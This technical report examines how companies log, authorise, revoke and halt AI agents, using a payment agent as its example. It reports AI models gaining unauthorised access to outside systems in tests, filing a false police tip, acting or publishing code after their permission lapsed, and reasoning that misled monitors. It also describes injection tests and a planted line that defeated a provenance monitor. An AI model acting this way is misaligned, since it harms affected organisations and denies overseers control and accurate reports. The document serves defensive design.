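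These results follow from the mathematics, so the ten attempts mainly confirm that the program applies it correctly. They would be too few to support a statistical claim. The simulated intruder was fairly weak. One who recalculated the later chain values and the saved tree would have gone undetected until the auditor compared the log with an outside checkpoint. Shah and Kathrotia exclude that intruder from their design by assuming that the operator will not rewrite the log.

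Logging an event with every protection in place took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain text log. The structured entries were also easier to search. When the researchers looked for the check that had evaluated a destructive command, a text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, one of them relevant, while a search of the structured log by field returned only the relevant entry. The researchers had planted the failures and chosen the questions themselves, so the difference may be smaller when investigating a real incident.

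### Events that never reached the log

An intact chain of 50 payment records doesn't show whether the agent also made a 51st payment that was never recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, because the recorder cannot log an action that bypasses it. Shah and Kathrotia warn that an attacker may steer an agent onto an unlogged route, or send so many events that the log's buffer overflows.

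An auditor can use sequence numbers to detect some omissions. The enforcement point can number each payment before it goes to the bank and include the number in the payment reference. If the log contains numbers 1,042 and 1,044 but not 1,043, the auditor knows to look for the missing payment. But a payment that bypasses the enforcement point never gets a number, so it leaves no gap in the sequence.

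The bank's own statement would still list that payment. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends relying on logs that the receiving system creates and treating an agent's account of itself as "just a claim, not evidence". The company making the payment needs its own record as well as the bank's, because the bank can confirm that money moved but not that a manager approved it.

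Software should check every payment for a matching log entry, because a sample is likely to miss rare omissions. If five of 10,000 payments have no entry, a random sample of 100 has about a 5% chance of including any of them.

The program that compares the agent registry with what the company's machines are running could check every hour for three kinds of mismatch:

- an agent that is running but not in the registry;
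- an agent that the registry lists as active but that is not running;
- an agent whose configuration hash differs from the approved one.

That program may miss an agent on an employee's laptop, so the company should also check which credentials its other systems have recorded as used.

The log should be in a store where the agent's software can add entries but cannot change existing ones. Besides improving security, this protects the log from being erased when agent software undoes a failed task by restoring an earlier state, as it sometimes does. Shah and Kathrotia keep the log and the approvals separate so that a restoration does not erase them.

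A log can also include every tool call and still not show what went wrong. In Shah and Kathrotia's 120 runs with deliberate faults, a log containing only tool calls was enough to trace the fault to the right step in 16.7% of cases. Recording what moved between the agent's instructions, memory and tools raised this to 98.3%. When they removed the fields that link each piece of information to its source, the rate fell to 48.3%.

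### Entries that were false when written

A hash chain preserves a false log entry as securely as a true one. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study in which a monitor checked where an agent's information had come from. One planted line of text defeated the check in most of the runs the monitor would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by having software match each result to the tool call that produced it, instead of relying on the origin stated in the text.

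A model's written reasoning is another doubtful record. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests, and that the models had believed the systems were part of a simulation. In a later report, Anthropic withdrew that explanation as too strong because it had relied on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Further experiments suggested that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. Anthropic also found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed one incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that no real system was at risk.

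Bindschaedler and colleagues log the action the model proposed, the action the software carried out and the observed effect. They leave out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and contractual reasons. But Anthropic's investigators relied heavily on written reasoning, so a company that is allowed to keep it should probably do so, and label it as the model's own account.

### A proof that the rules allowed an action

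An outsider normally has to take a company's word that its rules allowed a logged payment. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) presents a proof of concept that attaches such a proof to an agent's request. With a system like this, a business partner might confirm that a payment was within the agent's limit without learning the limit.

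The policy is a fixed set of equations. The agent's software enters its secret key, its private attributes (such as the limit) and its plan, and calculates a proof that they satisfy the equations. It then sends the gateway the proof with the agent's public identifier, a hash of the plan, a single-use number and the time. The gateway checks the proof and rejects any number it has seen before. If someone changes the plan, its hash no longer matches the proof.

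Over 20 runs on a desktop computer, preparing the inputs took an average of 62 milliseconds, creating the proof took 352 and verifying it took 309. The proof occupied 805 bytes. The times include starting a new program at each stage, so a service that ran continuously would be faster. The three stages together took about 0.7 seconds, compared with 53 milliseconds for the ordinary check in Uchibeke's system. A company could reduce the time spent on proofs by proving a whole plan once instead of each action, but the agent would then have more time to depart from the plan.

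The proof covers the policy as encoded, so a mistake in the equations produces valid proofs of wrong decisions. The published conditions also do not require a trusted party to vouch for the private attributes. Unless a company adds that requirement, an agent's software could supply whatever limit it needed.

A correct proof does not establish what the software did afterwards. The software could obtain a proof for a payment of £4,800 and then send £48,000. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández describe this gap as structural, because the calculation finishes before the action happens. Closing it requires evidence from the time of execution, such as a signed receipt. Nobody has independently audited their prototype's equations, and its users must trust whoever did the initial cryptographic setup. For most companies, an ordinary signed decision matched with the bank's record is cheaper and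 covers more of what an auditor wants to know.

### Should an agent stop when its log fails?

If the Agent Flight Recorder cannot reach the blockchain, the agent keeps working and the recorder stores its entries locally. This leaves the entries open to rewriting for longer. A full disk is more serious, because the software may be unable to write any entries.

The arguments about an unreadable safety list also apply when agents can't write to the log. If agents can act without a log, anyone who fills the disk can act without being recorded, but if every agent stops, filling the disk is an easy way to halt the company's work.

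Some actions should wait for a log entry, and others need not. Before making a payment, the software can log the details and confirm that the entry is safely stored. It then sends the money and records the result. If it cannot write the first entry, it holds the payment. If it crashes before recording the result, the auditor can see the unfinished entry and ask the bank what happened. Uchibeke's system lacks this protection because it writes its log entry after replying. Software can still read a public price list or take emergency action to limit harm without a log.

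Reserve storage gives engineers time to repair the fault. At 512 bytes an entry, one gigabyte holds about two million entries. If 2,000 agents each produce one entry a second, they fill it in about 16 minutes. Each agent therefore needs its own quota, so that one agent stuck in a loop cannot use up the space needed to record other agents' payments. Shah and Kathrotia list flooding among the attacks their design does not solve.

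### What does European law require?

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The article does not require cryptographic protection against tampering, as Bindschaedler and colleagues note. Other articles require providers and the organisations that use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

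According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the start date for the duties on high-risk systems has moved to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would fall in the first group, while one that only pays invoices would probably fall in neither.

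### How long did incidents in 2026 go unnoticed?

Anthropic had records of its models' unauthorised access long before anyone noticed it. The company began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and identified three cases by the next day. The earliest dated from April, and members of Congress complained in a letter published by Rep. Casar's office that it had gone undetected for roughly three months.

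Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a set of transcripts that should have been included. In August it found them and identified a fourth incident, from January, so the delay in detection was longer than it had first appeared. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity. An inventory of every test run and its network access would make a missing set easier to spot.

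In a separate incident, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* give the same dates, which come from the police. The department's website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators, but the police called the delay "unacceptable".

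| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When Anthropic told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access, found in the later search | January | August | By the time of its later report |
| Earliest unauthorised access in the first search | April | 24 July | 27 July |
| False tip to the police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the access themselves. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the test logs as they were written would have helped expose the problem sooner. Tamper-evident storage would not have helped, since nobody had altered the records.

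TechRadar reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of an incident and that Google took about four months to confirm one. These figures come from the Mitiga co-founder's article, not the companies' own statements, and are less certain than Anthropic's dates.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that reporting duties under the AI Act begin when a company knows about an incident. A deadline that starts then could have shortened the nine days between Anthropic's discovery of the false tip and its call to the police, but not the 72 days before the discovery.

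Affected organisations also need to keep their logs long enough for incidents to be discovered. According to TechRadar, many keep them for 90 days. Under that limit, the Philadelphia police, who heard about the tip after 81 days, would have had nine days to save the evidence. Logs from January would have been deleted months before Anthropic found the fourth incident, and even a six-month limit could have been too short.

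## How does a withdrawn permission reach agents that are already running?

At 10:50 the head of operations removes a compromised payment agent from the registry. Any program that checks the registry from then on will refuse the agent. But the agent has been working since 9:00, and much of what it needs to make payments is now stored outside the registry.

| What the agent left behind | Why it still works after 10:50 | What ends it |
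|---|---|---|
| A token valid until 11:04 | The payment gateway checks only the signature and the expiry time | Expiry, or a check against a revocation list |
| A cached decision | The gateway reuses an earlier "allow" instead of asking again | The end of the cache's lifetime |
| Thirty payments queued for 18:00 | The queue accepted them before the withdrawal | A new check as each payment leaves the queue |
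| A helper agent | It has a token of its own | Cancelling every permission that came from its parent |

Shutting down an agent's process may not stop the work it started. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an operator who receives a successful reply to a cancellation request, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. The work continues because a remote queue has already accepted a message that another program can act on. The token may also have been used to obtain a second token, or to authorise an operation that finishes without anyone checking the token again. Both A2A, which connects agents to each other, and MCP, which connects them to tools, treat cancellation as a request that the other side tries to carry out, without guaranteeing that the work has stopped.

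### Four ways to spread a withdrawal

With short-lived credentials, the service that issues tokens doesn't issue the agent a new one when its current token expires, so the payment gateway doesn't need to be notified. If tokens last 15 minutes and the agent renewed its token just before its permission was withdrawn at 10:50, it can keep making payments for almost 15 minutes more.

With polling, the gateway downloads the revocation list at fixed intervals, say every five minutes. To save time, it may also reuse each decision for two minutes. In the worst case, the company withdraws the agent just after a download, and the gateway stores a fresh "allow" just before the next one. The agent then has seven minutes. An agent that takes ten actions a minute could take

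10 × 15 = 150 actions

under the token's expiry alone, and

10 × (5 + 2) = 70 actions

with polling. If every action were a payment of £4,800, the company could lose £720,000 or £336,000. A withdrawal at a random moment would on average leave about half as much time, so the expected numbers are nearer 75 and 35 actions. A daily budget of £20,000 would stop the agent after four payments under either method. For large payments, a spending limit can therefore matter more than a fast withdrawal, but it does nothing to stop an agent from sending out customers' data.

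A company can also push a notice to every gateway as soon as it withdraws an agent. Shajari mentions an industry format for such notices, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, which cooperating services can use to reduce access. A notice may arrive within a couple of seconds, but it has to reach every gateway the agent can use. If each of 200 gateways has an independent 1% chance of missing it, the chance that at least one does is

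1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The sender of a withdrawal should request an acknowledgement from each gateway, resend the withdrawal until the acknowledgement arrives, and assume until then that the gateway still lets the agent through.

A lease is a permission that lapses unless a controller program keeps renewing it. If a lease lasts two minutes and the controller renews it every 30 seconds, an agent whose permission is withdrawn can keep acting for at most two minutes, or 20 actions. An agent that still has permission can miss two renewals in a row and keep running. With 2,000 agents, the controller has to send about 67 renewals a second. If the controller breaks down, every agent stops within two minutes, which can do harm if an agent is midway through a task.

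The methods differ most when a message gets lost.

| Method | Longest delay if all goes well | Actions at ten a minute | If a message gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute token, no revocation list | 15 minutes | 150 | The withdrawn agent still stops on time. A legitimate agent whose renewal fails stops too |
| List polled every 5 minutes, 2-minute cache | 7 minutes | 70 | Each missed download adds 5 minutes, until the list or the token expires |
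| Pushed notice | A few seconds | 1 or none | The agent continues until some other limit stops it |
| 2-minute lease | 2 minutes | 20 | The withdrawn agent still stops on time. A legitimate agent stops after a longer outage |

Polling and pushed notices fail open when communication breaks down, whereas expiring tokens and leases fail closed. A company can combine a pushed notice with a lease. If 99% of notices arrive within two seconds and the lease catches the rest, the average delay is at most

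0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 120 ≈ 3 seconds

An attacker who can block the notices still gets the full two minutes, so the lease determines the worst case.

### Withdrawing permission from a chain of agents

Suppose the payment agent started a helper to read invoices, and the helper started another to turn scanned pages into text. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent in such a chain a grant that specifies its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data and operations it covers, where the data may go, and how many more levels of delegation may follow. Each grant is narrower than the one above it, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends, so if the payment agent may send data only to the bank and the clerk, neither helper can obtain permission to send it anywhere else.

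Revoking a grant also revokes every grant below it. Before each action, a program outside the model checks that the agent's own grant allows the action and that every grant above it is still active. The check matters when work waits in a queue, because a helper may start its task an hour after the company revoked the parent grant.

In five test cases, a helper attempted its normal task after the cancellation. An ordinary allowlist let all five attempts through because the destinations were still on the list, while DelegateGuard refused all five. Any correct implementation would refuse them, so the result mainly confirms that DelegateGuard's code matches its design.

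A broader test put misleading instructions into 45 runs of office tasks. Data leaked in 38 runs without a check and in nine with DelegateGuard. All nine involved code reviews, where the agent was allowed to post a public comment and DelegateGuard did not inspect the comment's contents. DelegateGuard also depends on the original grant being correct. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside destination to the grant, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, though DelegateGuard still blocked agents that tried to use a revoked grant. Each check took one or two microseconds. The prototype has no expiry times, so a grant lasts until somebody revokes it.

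If two people share a helper, cancelling the whole chain when the clerk loses her permission also stops her colleague's work. But if the company leaves the helper running, the helper may finish the clerk's payments using the colleague's permission. Zhu and Wang propose cancelling whatever relied on the clerk's permission, unless another current permission is enough by itself and the software explicitly moves the task to that permission in a single step.

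### What must the system remember?

To decide which tasks can continue after a permission is withdrawn, the software needs a record of where each permission came from. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has scheduled a data export before its manager, another agent, loses its permission. If the exporting agent got its permission only from the manager, the export must not go ahead. If the company had also granted the exporting agent permission directly, the export may go ahead. Until the withdrawal, a list of current permissions looks the same in both cases.

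The number of such hidden differences grows quickly. Suppose a company grants a permission to agent A, which passes it to B, which passes it to C. Three further grants are possible: from the company to B, from the company to C, and from A to C. Each may or may not exist, so there are

2³ = 8

possible histories. All three agents have the permission in every one of them, but for any two histories, some series of withdrawals would lead to different results. With N agents in the chain, there are N(N − 1)/2 possible extra grants, and the system needs at least one bit of memory for each. For 2,000 agents that comes to 1,999,000 bits, or about 250 kilobytes for each permission. A database can store this easily, but a short summary in a model's prompt cannot.

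Choi and colleagues tested language models on pairs of cases that had the same current permissions but required opposite answers after a withdrawal. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both cases correctly.

| What the model had | Model | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of up to 256 tokens | Four open models | 0, 0, 0 and 2 of 16 |
| The summary and a trusted "allow" or "deny" | The same four | 16, 16, 16 and 15 of 16 |
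| A summary of up to 256 tokens | GPT-5.6 | 0 of 32 |
| The full history | GPT-5.6 | 30 of 32 |
| Notes it had kept itself | Qwen and Gemma | 57 and 61 of 96 |
| An exact record of the grants | Qwen and Gemma | 94 and 88 of 96 |

GPT-5.6's result of zero does not measure its reasoning, because the two summaries in each pair were identical and no model could have told the cases apart. The results for notes are more worrying. The models lost necessary details as they updated their notes, although an exact record would have fitted in the space available, and they sometimes answered wrongly from notes that were good enough. The tests used artificial cases and few models, but there is little reason to rely on a model's memory of withdrawals when a database can store them.

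In a further test, Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions in each of two sets of 128 runs. All eight took effect when the authorisation check was only advisory, and none did when software enforced it.

### The gap between the check and the payment

A payment can pass its check at 10:49 and reach the bank at 10:51. If the company withdrew the approval at 10:50, the payment is unauthorised even though the check was correct when it ran. The payment service may miss the withdrawal even if it confirms that the invoice and the supplier's record have not changed.

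Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes checking again at the moment an action takes effect. The check and the action form a single operation, so that nothing can change between them. For a payment, the software would need to establish that:

- the approval is still in force;
- the facts behind it, such as the version of the supplier's record, are still current;
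- any earlier step it depends on has finished;
- the payment is exactly the one approved;
- nobody has cancelled the task that led to it.

All five conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose a manager approves a payment when the supplier's record is at version 7. The record then changes to version 8, with a new account number, and she approves a payment to that account. She later becomes suspicious and withdraws the second approval, but forgets to withdraw the first. A program that tests each condition separately would find that the first approval is in force and that the second matches the current record, so it would pay, even though neither approval meets both conditions.

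One option is simply to tell the agent that its approval has gone. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on business tasks whose instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or one of its conditions lapsed. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorised change, out of 36 unless otherwise stated.

| Model | No notice | Notice of the change | A tool for checking the status |
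|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's safety filter blocked some of the test requests. A timely notice worked well for the three strongest models. A status tool helped only if the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol used it in 34 of 36 runs and Sonnet in 12. Most of Qwen's failures after a notice were changes it had requested before the notice could arrive.

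Sometimes the model has no chance to react to a withdrawn permission. The LangChain framework runs an approved call without rechecking the approval. In tests where the conditions changed between approval and execution, it carried out all 28 unauthorised changes. The same calls failed once Santos-Grueiro added a check at the point where they took effect. In a separate set of programming tasks, three models published code to a live system in all 12 cases after losing permission. The code passed its tests each time, so a company that measured only completed work would have missed the problem. With the extra check, none of the code reached the live system, and in 11 of 12 cases the agent published to a test system instead, as its instructions allowed.

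When approvals and payments are in separate systems, a single operation cannot cover both. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, which the approval service issues for one exact payment and which the payment service can use once before it expires. A reservation works like a lease and can outlive a withdrawal by a short time. With the services on two cloud machines and 16 programs working at once, about 97% of actions finished within a 100-millisecond reservation and practically all within 300 milliseconds. The whole process took around 57 milliseconds when the system was not busy. Even with a one-second reservation, an agent that takes ten actions a minute would on average get through

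10 / 60 ≈ 0.17 actions

after a withdrawal.

However, the check can refuse harmless work. When 16 programs tried to change the same record, the first succeeded and the other 15 failed because their approvals referred to the old version. The study used artificial tasks and ran each one once per condition, so its counts do not predict how often agents in ordinary use would act on a lapsed approval.

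### Authority that changes without a withdrawal

An agent's authority can also lapse even when nobody has removed a permission or edited a rule. Suppose a company lets its invoice agent pay up to £5,000 alone because tests showed that it matched suppliers correctly. Those tests assumed that the supplier directory was accurate. If someone later finds false entries in the directory, the tests are still genuine, but they no longer justify the limit.

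Shajari's continuous authorisation links each permission to the evidence that supports it. When conditions change, the software works out which evidence still applies and recalculates what the agent may do, never exceeding the limits a person set. Each time the agent's authority changes, the software raises a number called the epoch. In Shajari's example, a trading agent's order enters a queue under epoch 41. Before the order leaves the queue, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit and starts epoch 42. The enforcement point rejects the order, which then needs a complete new authorisation. If an enforcement point cannot confirm that its copy of the epoch is recent enough, it refuses the action or asks for a fresh decision.

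How much protection this gives depends on where the last check takes place.

| Last check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| When the agent makes the request | The agent's authority may change while the action waits |
| Just before the call to an outside provider | It may change before the provider accepts the action |
| As the provider accepts the action | Protection ends once the provider has accepted |
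| In the same transaction as a change to the company's own database | An outdated change cannot take effect there, but later effects elsewhere need their own checks |

Shajari tested the idea with a trading program and a simulated broker. The program's gateway rejected outdated orders, but the tests did not cover the stronger arrangements in the lower half of the table. The design also works only if something detects the change in conditions. Because a single epoch covers all of an agent's authority, cutting its spending limit also invalidates a queued request to read a report.

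### Do stop controls stop agents?

Most agent frameworks have controls that pause a run for approval, cancel it or limit its time. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether any action could still take effect after someone had used such a control. None of the six widely used frameworks in the study passed every test. Five of them can ask for approval before an action, but in all five some other action could go ahead during the pause, and clicking "reject" afterwards was too late to stop it. In all six, some work could finish after the user had received confirmation of a cancellation.

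Khan also ran live models on one of the frameworks, LangGraph. In 215 of 1,200 runs (18%), an action took effect while the run was waiting for approval, which shows that a pause can fail without any attack. The rate varied from zero for a DeepSeek model to 44% for GPT-4o, an older model. Khan chose tasks likely to expose the fault, so the 18% is not an estimate for everyday use. On a public set of customer-service tasks, models mostly made their changes one at a time, so the fault could rarely occur.

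When Khan sent every action through a separate gate outside the framework, none of the 1,200 runs acted during the pause. The gate added about a millisecond to each change. Such a gate works only if no action can bypass it. Results for time limits varied between frameworks. One framework rejected an unsafe combination of settings, which suggests that developers can avoid at least some of these faults.

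*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sets out what a stop should guarantee in the software that runs an agent. Tests supported three of the guarantees: no new tool or model request starts, open approval requests close, and helpers stop and report who stopped them. However, one stop test failed once in ten grouped runs, and nobody found the cause. Two guarantees are still unmet: the program crashes on exit after a correct stop, and it can give the model a false account of what happened. For example, if a stop closes an approval request, the model receives a message that someone denied the action, though nobody did. If the agent later resumes, a false report that a payment never ran may lead it to send the payment again.

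### When can the company be sure, and what is beyond recall?

Zhu and Wang describe how a company could establish that a withdrawn permission can no longer cause new effects. The company first records the withdrawal, so that nobody can issue new permissions based on the old one. Each service that carries out actions then installs a "fence", which rejects anything that still relies on the old permission. Finally, the company accounts for everything the services accepted before their fences were in place, including messages in transit between services. Without this last step, a payment could still go through if one service correctly reported an empty outbox just before sending the payment request, and the next correctly reported an empty inbox just before receiving it.

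The procedure has three possible results: the permission is finished, it is still active somewhere, or its status is unknown. If a service does not reply, the result is "unknown", however long the company waits. In a small test without real outside services, late actions went through in all three runs that lacked fences and in none of the four that had them. The result can never be "finished" if a provider offers no fence, no expiry and no way to query its state.

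Even that result does not reverse actions already taken. Once a bank has accepted a payment, no later epoch, fence or withdrawal of permission can make the bank refuse it. The recipient may return the money, but nobody can make an outsider forget a list of salaries. A refund request or a correction is a new action that needs its own permission. The payment agent no longer has any permissions, so a person or another agent has to take over. They can start with the record of what each service accepted before its fence. If the bank's fence was in place at 10:57, they would have up to 70 payments to check.

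## Which design rules follow, and how are they tested?

A company can avoid much of the slow work of tracing 70 payments after a withdrawal by deciding in advance what its software will do when a control fails. Most of the nine rules below apply Saltzer and Schroeder's principles to cases where a list, a rule or a log stops working.

| Rule and reason | Failure it prevents | Test that would show a breach |
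|---|---|---|
| Refuse an action whose status is unknown, because a failed lookup is no evidence of permission | A damaged denylist lets every account through | Delete the denylist and pay an account that was on it |
| Never count an error as permission, because an attacker may be able to cause the error | The software skips a broken prohibition and pays | Remove a field that a prohibition needs, then send the payment |
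| Decide an agent's authority outside its model, because anyone whose text the model reads can influence it | A forged invoice persuades the agent to approve its own payment | Replace the model with a script that makes forbidden requests and claims to have approval |
| Give new tools and new agents no permissions until somebody grants them, because nobody has yet judged what they could do | An update adds an email tool, and the agent can use it the same day | Add a tool that no rule mentions and call it |
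| Require more authority to restore access than to remove it, because a wrong removal is usually easier to undo | A thief with one manager's account restarts a withdrawn agent | Retire an agent from one account, then try to restore it from the same account |
| Check permission again as the action takes effect, because it may lapse while the action waits | A queued payment goes out after the company withdraws its approval | Withdraw the approval while the payment is in the queue |
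| Log a risky action before carrying it out, because the software may crash in between | Money leaves with no record of who approved it | Fill the log and send a payment |
| Give a reason for every refusal, because a broken list and a forbidden request need different repairs | One unreadable file looks like thousands of unapproved suppliers | Damage the supplier list and read the reasons in the log |
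| Choose safe stopping states in advance, because software may be unable to weigh the consequences during a failure | An agent stops halfway through moving supplier records | Block the agent after each step in turn and check what still works |

The rule about unknown status has exceptions. While a list is unreadable, a company can still let its agents read public information or take emergency actions it approved beforehand.

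### Putting the rules into practice

When software outside the model decides what an agent may do, designers must still choose whose permissions it applies. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says that an agent doing a job for the whole business, such as sorting support tickets, should act under its own permissions. An agent doing a task for one person should be able to do only what both the agent and that person are allowed to do. If the invoice agent may pay up to £5,000 and a junior clerk up to £2,000, the agent's limit when it works for her is £2,000. Thakker rules out lending the agent her login, because that would give it access to everything she can reach.

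Thakker also warns that a gateway that holds credentials and attaches them to any request an agent makes becomes a "confused deputy", a program that someone else tricks into misusing its authority. The gateway keeps the bank password away from the agent but will use it on the agent's behalf, so the gateway needs a separate identity for each agent, narrow permissions and an allowlist of destinations. He also warns about companies that give an agent a short-lived token and leave a "refresh token" beside it. The agent can use the refresh token to obtain new tokens, so in practice it holds a long-lived secret.

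An agent can break the rule about its own authority even when there is no attacker. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a developer recalls a test agent that tried to change someone's access when its job was only to file a request. The article recommends that people confirm higher-risk requests with something the agent cannot produce, such as a fingerprint or a tap on their own device. A signed-in session may be enough for routine requests. Reserving the extra step for higher-risk requests limits approval fatigue, which Ryan Galluzzo of NIST also warned about at an industry conference, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

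The rule for new tools guards against what the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity group, calls "identity drift". Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* explains that this happens when an agent's abilities grow while its level of authorisation stays the same. Thakker accepts a short list of forbidden commands as a first step for a team just starting to use coding agents. However, such a denylist permits any new command that a software update adds.

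Choosing a safe stopping state takes preparation that few people will manage during an incident. Saul (2026), who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to incidents, recommends preparing a decision tree for each system. It should set out which parts the company can isolate without breaking its live services, and the consequences of doing nothing. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that an unprepared company may suspend far more than it needs to if it cannot tell how far an incident has spread.

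### What official guidance covers

Three controls in NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security measures, resemble some of these rules. The first denies network traffic by default and allows it by exception. The second requires a system to fail in a known state, which the organisation chooses beforehand for each kind of failure. The third, dual authorisation, requires two people to approve any command that the organisation considers sensitive enough. Special Publication 800-53 advises organisations to consider the risks of dual authorisation where public safety may depend on an immediate response.

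None of the three controls was written for AI agents, so a company has to extend the first from network traffic to tool calls and decide for itself which state is safe. The "known state" control supports fail-safe design but does not always require refusing access, because the known state can be a locked payment system or an unlocked fire exit.

NIST's newer guidance deals with agents directly. In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked companies how agents differ from other software and how an organisation might identify them. More than 600 responses helped shape ten principles, which NIST published on 27 October in a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Each agent should have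 its own identity, which an auditor can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to attempt.

In August, NIST wrote that guardrails inside the model were "not yet fully equipped" to handle agents' security problems. The October post is firmer and calls guardrails alone "insufficient". NIST intends organisations to combine the principles and apply them according to risk. For example, preventing a confused deputy requires controlled delegation, minimal permissions, rules kept separate from the agent, and decisions that are always the same for the same facts.

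Eleven days earlier, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had published ten practices for incidents during the training and testing of agents. The document uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, as US federal agencies have done since a September 2026 executive order. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, reports that the practices build on NIST's framework for responding to security incidents. The National Law Review calls them the first government effort of their kind, although six government agencies had issued guidance on agentic AI in May.

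Organisations should expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in their controls. After an incident, the organisation should shut down the affected runs, revoke any credentials they reached and pause similar agents. Before restarting, it should rebuild from versions it has verified and check that its monitors, logs, network allowlists, permission limits and shutdown controls work. It should also verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did.

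| Rule | The three SP 800-53 controls | NIST's ten principles, as Biometric Update summarises them | Incident practices, as the National Law Review summarises them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the unknown | Deny network traffic by default | Keep access minimal | Use strict network allowlists |
| Decide outside the model | Not covered | Separate permission from the agent's own choices | Keep agents away from monitors and logs |
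| Take more authority to restore access | Require two people for chosen commands | Involve people when the stakes rise | Restart only when leaders accept the remaining risk |
| Log risky actions | Not covered, though other controls in the catalogue deal with logs | Keep a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter | Keep tamper-resistant logs with times |
| Give reasons for refusals | Not covered | Not mentioned | Keep a record of rejected tool calls |
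| Choose safe stopping states | Fail in a known state | Not mentioned | Shut down affected runs and pause similar agents |

The documents agree most on narrow permissions, human involvement in risky decisions and records that agents cannot change. Neither summary includes a rule for what an enforcement point should do when it cannot read its lists. A company could therefore follow every practice in the right-hand column and still run software that treats a missing denylist as empty, unless its checks before a restart happened to expose the fault.

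The incident practices also have a narrower scope than the nine rules. They define an SI control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions count as instructed, so if hidden instructions in a forged invoice lead the payment agent to send money to a thief, the company has had a security incident but not an SI control incident. The payment rules need to stop the transfer whether or not it counts as an SI control incident. TechRadar adds that the practices list four layers to monitor (the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network) but omit the accounts and tokens through which an agent acts on other companies' systems. For the payment agent, that leaves out the bank's record of which credential the agent used.

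US federal agencies must select controls from SP 800-53 for their own systems, while most private companies can choose whether to use it. The two October documents are voluntary. A lawyer writing in the National Law Review nevertheless expects the incident practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and advises companies to review their contracts and record-keeping rules. No court has yet had time to test that prediction.

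### What existing frameworks and standards provide

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten of its principles. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined the gap in more detail in *Delegation Without Trust*, assuming that an attacker controls everything the model writes. A system passes only if the agent still cannot exceed its delegated authority, cannot use a stolen credential outside the program the credential belongs to, and leaves a record of who authorised what.

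They derive eight requirements from this standard and compare them with four agent frameworks and nine security standards. Three of the frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, provide none of the eight by default. The fourth, the authorisation rules in MCP (the protocol that connects agents to tools), is also one of the nine standards.

| Requirement | Do MCP's authorisation rules provide it? | Standards that provide it directly |
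|---|---|---|
| Trace every grant back to a person | Partly | Token Exchange, Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Only ever narrow authority when delegating | No | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Tie each token to the program that received it | Partly | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Give tokens short lives | Yes | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, Token Exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
| Replace keys automatically | Partly | SPIFFE |
| Make withdrawals reach enforcement points promptly | Partly | None |
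| Keep a complete, tamper-evident log | No | None |
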